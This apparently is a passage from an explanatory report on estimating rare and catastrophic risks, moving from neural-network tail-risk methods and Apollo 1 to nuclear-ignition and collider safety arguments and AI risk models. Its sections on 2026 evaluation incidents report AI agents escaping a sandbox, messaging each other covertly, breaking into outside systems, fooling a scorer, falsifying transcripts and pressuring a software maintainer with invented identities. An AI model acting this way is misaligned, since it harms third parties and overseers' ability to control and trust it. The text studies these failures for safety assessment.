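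In the experiments, such forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the researchers had sampled. The forecasts covered behaviours such as giving dangerous chemical instructions and choosing actions that gain power. The method assumes that the pattern continues and that later prompts come from the same population as the tested ones. It would miss the planted trigger if no sampled prompt came close to it. Users who search for harmful prompts will also find worse ones than the method would predict from a random sample.

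The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes looking inside the model instead. Let *M*(*x*) be the action that a model suggests in response to a prompt *x*, and let *C* be a detector that gives 1 if the action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. If the prompts come from a distribution *D*, the quantity to estimate is

P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), with *x* drawn from *D*

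If this probability is small enough, even billions of samples may not include a catastrophe. But suppose researchers find that the detector fires only when 20 features of the network are active together, and that each is active for one prompt in 100. If the features are independent, researchers can calculate the probability as (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, without finding a catastrophic prompt.

The multiplication can underestimate the risk, just as it can when two safeguards share a power supply and their failure rates are multiplied. If one prompt in a million led the model to cause harm deliberately, that single cause could activate all 20 features, and the true probability would be close to one in a million. The center is hopeful about the method partly because a harmless model would almost never cause a complicated catastrophe by accident, whereas a model that only pretends to be harmless would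 sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity to cause harm. A rough estimate might therefore be enough to tell them apart.

For a whole network, the simplest version of the method works through the layers of calculation between prompt and answer. It models the numbers in the first layer as a bell curve, using their averages and how they vary together, then works out the closest bell curve for each following layer. The curve for the last layer gives the probability of a catastrophe. A more elaborate version describes each layer by a set of independent features. The center warns that this version's measure of fit may favour features that explain typical behaviour over those that matter for disasters.

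So far the approach has not beaten importance sampling, an older method in which researchers pick inputs likely to cause the rare event and then correct for that selection. If they make a trigger a thousand times more common in the sample, for example, they give each resulting failure a thousandth of the weight. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), compared the two kinds of method on small language models and found that importance sampling was more accurate, though both did better than random sampling. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that nobody knows how to build the catastrophe detector its method assumes. For now, the approach is still research, and developers cannot use it to certify a model.

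### Apollo 1

A test can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. On 27 January 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed into their Apollo capsule at Cape Kennedy to rehearse a countdown on the capsule's own power. Because the rocket beneath them contained no fuel, NASA did not class the test as hazardous, and no fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by at the pad.

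The capsule held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, more than three times the pressure planned for orbit. Nylon netting and Velcro burn fiercely in such an atmosphere. An electrical fault most probably started the fire, though investigators never established the exact source. The inner hatch opened inwards, and the rising pressure held it shut. Even in good conditions, the crew would have needed about 90 seconds to get out. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of fire, and all three men died.

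NASA's review board found that the organisations responsible had failed to recognise the test as dangerous. They had looked for rocket fuel, the usual hazard on a launch pad, and there was none. But the capsule had its own hazards, which the high oxygen pressure made worse than they would have been in space. NASA had also used pure oxygen in its earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules without a fatal fire, but there had been so few tests that this was weak evidence of safety. NASA later fitted a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, and diluted the oxygen with nitrogen while the capsule was on the ground.

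### OpenAI's hacking test

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. It had deliberately reduced their safeguards so that refusals would not hide their ability. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" in its first public statement, but the models found previously unknown flaws in a piece of supporting software, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

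Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI control, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to leave one another messages. Around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI first reported that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

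Most of the agents had already got the correct answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the scorer would check *how* they got the answers. OpenAI explains that its own version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The communication also undermined the test as a measurement. The rule of three and most other statistics for repeated trials assume that one trial does not affect the next, but here one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents' written reasoning suggests they were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people, but people rely on the same transcripts.

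OpenAI wrongly assumed that the sandbox would hold. It had tested the sandbox, but only against flaws its engineers knew about. The company's monitors for reading models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made this judgement in hindsight, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

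There had been warnings. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity disabled the supporting software. Security staff rebuilt it and let the tests resume, but the people in charge of the repair did not know what the messages meant. In control analysis terms, feedback existed but did not reach the people who could stop the tests.

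### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

The agents in AISI's test that month already had internet access, which the testers had given them so that they could download tools. The testers had also switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test, a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise that targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

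In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that several attempts had failed only because people were vigilant.

AISI had accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker, and did not revisit the decision in time. It also did not monitor the exercise as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Here too, there had been a warning in an earlier hacking test. A configuration error had made that test impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems.

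Impossible tasks contributed to both July incidents. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from the 198 that no model had solved. At AISI, faulty instructions in some runs implied that no solution existed within the rules. Impossible tasks cannot fully explain the incidents, because Mythos 5 also broke out of the exercise in runs where it had everything it needed.

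Experts disagree about what the behaviour means. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing methods nobody authorised, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this.

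Evidence supports both views. After its incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This supports Mitchell's emphasis on the conditions people set. It also makes these tests a poor guide to how often customers will see such behaviour. But companies also run models internally without all the customer safeguards, and the tests were fairly realistic for that use. Hobbhahn's concern applies there, especially given the runs in which Mythos 5 had a permitted way to finish.

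The disagreement matters less for the safety of the test itself. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Before resuming most of its tests, it restricted internet access, added live monitoring of each run, and changed how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also paused some of its training.

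### Counting the right trials

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests that the company thought were offline. The same outside partner ran all the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

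Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found nothing else as serious.

Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. But the model probably had no occasion to attack a real system in most of those transcripts, so they don't amount to 481 million trials. Three cases in 141,000 tests is 1 in 47,000, and some of those tests may have been offline after all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. Those runs combined open internet access with a hard hacking task and no filters, and they were not fully independent, because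 one agent left behind accounts that later agents found and used. The three rates come from different models and conditions, and none of them is the probability that a model in ordinary use will attack someone. To estimate that, testers would have to count only trials in which the model had similar opportunity and safeguards.

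## Risks that cannot be tried out: judging a catastrophe from theory

Engineers can repeat most tests after a failure. But if an atomic bomb had set fire to the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to repeat the test, and safely exploding smaller charges beforehand would not have ruled this out. Scientists who faced risks of this kind had to work from theory, helped by evidence from similar events that had already occurred in nature.

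### Could a bomb ignite the air?

During the Second World War, Manhattan Project scientists asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could start nuclear reactions in the air that would spread around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this in Los Alamos report LA-602. The report dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, so its reasoning may differ from what the scientists relied on before the test.

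Air is mostly nitrogen. At very high temperatures, two nitrogen nuclei can collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion and react, which releases energy. The hot air also loses energy as radiation. If, at some temperature, the reactions released energy faster than the air radiated it away, air heated to that temperature would keep getting hotter and ignite the air around it.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the energy gain. They assumed that every direct hit causes a reaction, that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, and that all of this energy stays where it is released. Their estimate of the energy loss rests on better-known physics. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, which give off radiation as they swerve past other nuclei, and the radiation escapes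 because air is transparent to it.

Even with these assumptions, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, to only a small factor at around 100 billion degrees. But a fission bomb would have had to consume more than a million kilograms of nuclear fuel, at perfect efficiency, to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature. The Nagasaki bomb consumed about one kilogram. In a very large fireball, the radiation would also collide with the hot electrons and carry off more of their energy, which would put out the reaction within a few hundred metres.

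The report did not rule out a "distant" possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Exaggerating the known reactions does not protect against a process that the physicists left out. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a mistake of that kind by weapon designers at Los Alamos in 1954. They neglected the contribution of one form of lithium to the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A 1979 study at the Livermore laboratory removed much of the remaining doubt about the atmosphere, concluding that no explosion could start a self-spreading nuclear reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

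Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, suggested decades later that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head". Bethe thought the figure was far too high.

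### Cosmic rays and surviving stars

Particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, raised the question again. Some people feared that a collision could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Another fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards and destroy everything in its path.

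Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York commissioned a *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* before it started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, did the same for its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) begins with cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Earth since it formed. More than 3 × 10²² of them have hit with at least the energy of an LHC collision. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the detector's lifetime, so the Earth has already survived the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand LHC programmes.

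That comparison is imperfect because the collision products move at different speeds. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on, so a heavy new particle could come out almost at rest and stay in the Earth. A cosmic ray hits a stationary proton, and whatever it creates keeps moving forward at nearly the speed of light, which would take it through the planet in about a twentieth of a second. The Earth's survival is therefore evidence of safety only if the planet would have stopped some of these particles.

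Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, worked out when the survival of the Earth and the Sun under cosmic-ray collisions would show that black holes made at the LHC are harmless. Theory predicts that such black holes would evaporate almost instantly, but the paper assumes for the sake of argument that they would not. If a black hole made by a cosmic ray had an electric charge, the Earth would stop it, or the Sun would if it were too heavy for the Earth to stop. A neutral black hole would probably collide with only about one particle on its way through the Earth, and the Sun could not stop it either. The survival of the Earth and the Sun therefore does not show that neutral black holes are harmless.

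White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop black holes made by cosmic rays. Black holes could form at the LHC only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger over short distances. The further this extra strength reaches, the faster a trapped black hole would grow. Giddings and Mangano calculated that if it fades within about 20 nanometres, a black hole could not grow significantly in the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it reaches further than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see and know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every distance. The physicists assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

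The original argument has another weakness. As Ord and colleagues explain, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if collisions destroyed most planets. Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years by then, based on a safety case with this flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. Evidence from distant stars avoids the problem because people on Earth would have survived the explosion of a faraway white dwarf and could have noticed it.

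More powerful colliders require a new calculation. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the calculation for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They had to consider ways black holes could form in space that earlier work had left out.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety report that gives a risk of one in a billion is really giving the risk *if its argument is sound*. Ord and colleagues write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument. The total risk is then

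P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Here P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*. Suppose the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000:

- Sound argument: 0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000000001
- Flawed argument: 0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

The total risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. More precise physics within the same argument would barely lower the total, which would still be about one in ten million even if the report's own estimate fell to one in a trillion. Halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve the total.

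The legal study *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of collider risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the reasoning behind that estimate had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and the risk given a flaw were also one in a billion, the total risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, 10²² times as high.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher, although it may be lower in physics than in medicine. An argument can go wrong in its arithmetic, its model of the situation, or the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was incomplete, as nobody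 yet knew about radioactivity. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. One of the strangelet analyses had about 30 steps, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong.

The risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed is much harder to justify. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and several unlikely things would all have to be true for the LHC to destroy the Earth. But if physicists are badly wrong about black holes, their sense of what is unlikely may be wrong too. In their example, Ord and colleagues put this risk at 1 in 1,000, which gives a total risk of one in a million. The formula gives no reason to prefer their number to 1 in 10,000 or one in a billion. It does show where a safety report needs to supply an argument, and the LHC reports partly did so by using evidence from stars as a fallback in case the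 theory of black hole evaporation failed.

A second argument helps less if it relies on the same theory as the first, because an error in that theory can undermine both, just as the loss of a shared power supply can disable two safeguards. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication, and having a "red" team try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team assesses it.

### How small is small enough?

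Before Kent objected, physicists had described some very weak results as reassuring. In the first version of Brookhaven's review, they wrote that an upper limit on the risk of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", a remark they later withdrew. A separate analysis put the limit at 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten years. Kent multiplied this limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and a society that is averse to large disasters should consider a small chance of killing everyone, with the same expected deaths, at least as bad.

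These were upper limits, and Kent stresses that the real risk could well be zero. The Moon's survival, for example, rules out a high risk but is consistent with either a very small risk or none. But an official who relies on the limit alone must be willing to proceed even if the risk is as high as the limit allows.

Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules on radioactive waste, which allow about a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills around five people. Killing everyone would be over a billion times worse, so the equivalent limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting future generations would lower it to about 10⁻²².

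This standard is nearly impossible to meet when combined with the flawed-argument formula. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion, and nobody knows how to demonstrate that. Kent answers the objection that such limits would stop progress by saying that people should try to reduce the risks before declaring that they can't. Others at the laboratories proposed comparing the risk with that of a large asteroid impact, which might wipe out humanity with a probability of around one in a billion per year. Kent replies that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one.

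The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is less persuasive than the calculation of expected deaths, because waste disposal may have unusually strict rules and an experiment can have large benefits. Some people would have accepted Compton's limit of three in a million, which corresponded to about 7,000 expected deaths, during a war that killed tens of millions. Whatever the right number is, Kent recommends that society agree on a limit well before the experiment and that people with no stake in the experiment take part in the assessment. The 2008 LHC review had five authors, four of whom worked at CERN.

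### A chain of probabilities for AI

Assessors of AI have no natural evidence comparable to the surviving stars. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead broke one route to catastrophe into six claims about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true.

| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
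| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome drastically reduces humanity's prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

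Carlsmith called the resulting 5% "highly-unstable" and raised it to more than 10% a year later. Using low or high estimates throughout gave a range from 1% to 40%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by just ten percentage points increases the product to 12%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 2%.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if they are right, but the method makes certain mistakes easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls one group of these mistakes the "multiple stage fallacy". To judge the fifth claim, for instance, readers have to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite earlier warnings. Control has evidently proved difficult in that world, so readers who still picture the present will give too low a probability. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80%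 will give a six-step story a probability of at most 26%, and the same story told in twelve steps at most 7%.

The chain also omits other routes to the same end. A company could build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, so Carlsmith treats the product as a lower limit and would add a percentage point or two. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* praises the reasoning but calls 5% "much too low". Carlsmith answers the general objection by noting that a shorter argument can hide how many things must happen for it to come true. Carlsmith also mentions reasons the estimate may be too high. Very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people Carlsmith discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

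The chain is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. Two people who estimate 1% and 40% can compare their tables and see whether they disagree about incentives or about humanity's ability to recover. They can then revise individual rows in light of new evidence. For example, Carlsmith's doubts about the second claim came mainly from the possibility that planning agents would not be very useful, and developers have since put considerable effort into building agents.

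The possibility of a flawed argument has a different effect here than it does for colliders. Allowing for error can hardly lower a one-in-a-billion estimate, but an estimate of 5% could be too high or too low, and the chance of an error is far greater than 1 in 1,000. If there were a 50% chance that Carlsmith's whole framework was mistaken, and the risk in that case was 1%, the total risk would fall to about 3%. If the risk in that case was 20%, the total would rise to about 13%.

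Neither result is small by the standards of other industries. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can ignore it. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a technology that could threaten humanity. Critics object that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. The principle is a good reason to investigate a risk, but it does not show on its own that a project should stop, which also depends on the benefits and on what other developers would do.

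### A required number

In 2025, Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of a very powerful AI system. Tegmark wants companies to do this before they build such a system, as the Manhattan Project's physicists assessed the risk of igniting the atmosphere before their test.

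Compton's own number is a poor model for companies to follow because nobody can reconstruct where it came from. LA-602 is a better model but would be hard to copy. It could cover every temperature because a few well-understood processes govern how hot air gains and loses energy. No comparable theory sets an upper limit on what a trained network will do, so a company's Compton constant would look more like Carlsmith's chain, as would the risk estimates that developers already make. Requiring companies to calculate one could still be useful if they had to publish each step for outsiders to challenge, since a percentage alone would mostly show how confident the company was.

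### Alternatives to a single probability

Some of the difficulty comes from using one number to express both chance and ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and have to estimate how likely a star is on the next roll.

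- Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- Only two sides definitely have no star, so up to four might have one. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- One in three of the sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable probability is 1/3.

The last answer assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Assuming instead that each hidden side is equally likely to have a star or be blank gives 5/12. Belief and Plausibility require neither assumption, and the gap between them, here 3/6, measures ignorance.

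For AI, Lohn suggests that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (*C*), certainty of no catastrophe (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the corresponding probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). An expert who says 25% could mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), a well-informed judgement that catastrophe is unlikely but quite possible, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), a judgement based on almost no evidence either way. A government might respond to the first judgement with safeguards and to the second by funding research.

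In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, while a worried group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief of 0.0005 and disagree only about the evidence *against* catastrophe. Nobody asked them, so it is unknown whether they did. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

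Combining experts' answers is more troublesome. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, the standard rules give a combined Belief of 32%, because each expert adds evidence for catastrophe and neither offers any against it. If they instead assign the rest to safety, the combined Belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce paradoxical results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. Anyone who publishes a combined figure would need to state which rule they used and how much ignorance each expert reported.

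## Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI systems

Carlsmith's chain of probabilities follows one route to catastrophe and relies largely on one person's judgement. Several groups have since tried to cover more routes and use more evidence. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers encourages this work by calling for "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the code does not define this phrase and that nobody agrees on what it should mean.

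### Hazards listed by what a system can do

A fault tree starts from parts that can break, and a trained network has no such parts. It may also find ways to fail that are missing from any diagram. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) liken the task to assessing a control system that might change its own program while it runs. Their framework, PRA for AI, begins with "aspects" of the system and its surroundings, in four groups:

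- Capabilities, such as finding flaws in software
- Domain knowledge, such as virology
- Affordances, meaning what the system can reach and do, such as sending email
- Impact domains, the parts of society or nature that could suffer, such as public health

An assessor goes through the groups and asks what harm each aspect could make easier. This includes what the model does badly as well as what it does well, since skill at writing code can help a criminal and coding mistakes can leave a security hole in a bank's website.

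The assessor then traces the pathway by which a harm could develop. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, a guide from the method's developer, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), divides a pathway into six elements. The example here is invented.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The model is good at finding flaws in software |
| Hazard close to the source | A criminal gang obtains attack code that it could not have written |
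| Intermediate steps | The gang breaks into a company that makes software for hospitals and tampers with an update |
| Propagation operator (how the harm spreads or grows) | Hundreds of hospitals install the same update |
| Hazard close to the harm | Hospitals without paper records cannot treat patients safely |
| Terminal aspect | Public health |

An assessor can start at either end of the table, which helps when the middle is unclear. CARMA accepts that nobody can map every pathway exactly. Assessors following the guide also look for bottlenecks, the things that currently prevent a harm. Here the bottleneck may be a shortage of skilled hackers. If the gang could already buy equally good attack code for a few thousand dollars, the model adds little to the risk.

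Next, the assessor estimates how likely the scenario is and how severe it would be. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend wide bands, such as one for each power of ten, because there are no accident records from which to calculate an exact probability. Suppose the assessor thinks the hospital attack has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and would kill between 100 and 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is then between 0.1 and 10 per year. An assessor can use this range to rank the attack above a scenario that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten people, but not to tell whether the attack meets a limit of one expected death per year.

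The results go onto a report card, which shows the highest level of risk in each group of aspects. The card can therefore miss a large total risk made up of many small ones. If a model had 500 separate routes to a catastrophe, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, none would stand out, but together they would amount to about 1 in 200 per year. CARMA has assessors read the card alongside a table that counts the scenarios at each level, which would show the 500 routes. Adding up the probabilities could still overstate the total, because two scenarios may describe the same event in different words.

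Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is a co-author of their paper. The framework does require assessors to write down their assumptions, so a critic can challenge a particular entry. A more informative test would be to have two teams assess the same model separately and see how often they choose the same bands.

### From attackers to damage

Most figures that AI developers publish about danger are test scores. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, hold that a score is only an input to a risk estimate. A score leaves out who would attack, which targets they would choose and how much damage they would do. SaferAI writes out a scenario from the hazard to the harm and then puts numbers on its steps.

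The hospital attack illustrates the calculation, again with invented numbers. Suppose 40 gangs each attack nine makers of hospital software a year. Each attack has an 8% chance of success, and a successful one causes $2.5 million in damage.

40 gangs × 9 attempts × 0.08 × $2.5 million = $72 million per year

Police records could help estimate the number of gangs and attempts, and insurance claims could help estimate the damage. Test scores matter most for estimating the chance of success. But a model that solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks does not give a gang a 40% chance of success, because a real attack has several stages and the company's staff may notice it. Experts therefore have to judge how much a model with that score would help at each stage. Touzet and colleagues want them to use a structured procedure that also checks how accurate their judgements usually are.

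If each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, independent errors would put the total between about $18 million and $288 million. But the errors may well share a cause. If experts underestimate how useful the model is, they will probably underestimate how many gangs take up hacking, how often they attack and how often they succeed. If all four inputs are too low, or all are too high, the total is wrong by a factor of 16, and the range widens to between $4.5 million and $1.15 billion.

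A shared cause also changes the average. Suppose the experts think the model is equally likely to help criminals greatly or to make no difference to them.

| | No difference | Great use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per gang | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 11% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $3 million | $2.5 million |
| Damage per year from 40 gangs | $20 million | $171.6 million | $95.8 million |

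Multiplying the averages in the first three rows gives the original $72 million, but the true average is a third higher because the bad values occur together. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticize some older cybersecurity methods for treating the factors as independent or only weakly related.

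One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities influence which others. The arrows would run from usefulness to criminals to attempts, success and damage. A test result can then update the whole estimate. Suppose a model that is very useful to criminals would pass a certain hacking test 80% of the time, and a model that is useless to them would pass it 20% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model is very useful to criminals from 50% to 80%, and the expected damage from $95.8 million to about $141 million.

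Such networks quickly become hard to fill in. If an outcome depends on ten yes-or-no questions, experts may have to supply a probability for each of 1,024 combinations of answers. Jackson and colleagues say the method is limited by the computation it requires and by the difficulty of getting accurate estimates from experts. They add that established cybersecurity models assume human attackers with fairly stable habits, so those models cannot represent an AI system that attacks on its own or improves month to month.

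### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models as of 15 July for three dangers: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment has the most formal structure. It covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

Anthropic defines the risk as the catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned computations by these models, counting only harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It splits the total into three parts:

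Risk = covered + uncovered + deliberately engineered

Covered risk comes from misalignment that nobody intended and that does harm through one of eight listed pathways. Uncovered risk is the same, but through a pathway missing from the list. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system put there on purpose, for example by tampering with training data. The eight pathways fall into four pairs:

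- A model undermines safety research, either by holding back effort in general or by sabotaging particular work.
- It helps future misaligned models, by hiding flaws in code or by poisoning their training data.
- It escapes oversight, by copying its weights to outside computers or by running without permission inside the company.
- It undermines research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

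Anthropic then divides covered risk by type of misalignment. "Known" misalignment is the kind that the company has reason to believe exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it needs conditions so narrow that training and testing could miss them. For each type, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

Probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

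The ratings are in words:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calls these equations accounting identities, which are true by definition, and doubts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that anyone can measure their terms. Readers can still use the equations to ask which factor a piece of evidence affects. The larger problem is that the table rates the factors in words, which cannot be multiplied. Two "low" factors give 1 in 100 if "low" means 10%, but 1 in 10,000 if it means 1%, so two readers could accept every rating in the table and still disagree a hundredfold about the result.

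The two unknown types are also less distinct than the table suggests. Mowshowitz notes that the narrow condition could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Misalignment of this kind would rarely appear in the laboratory but would be common outside it.

### The claim that supports the others

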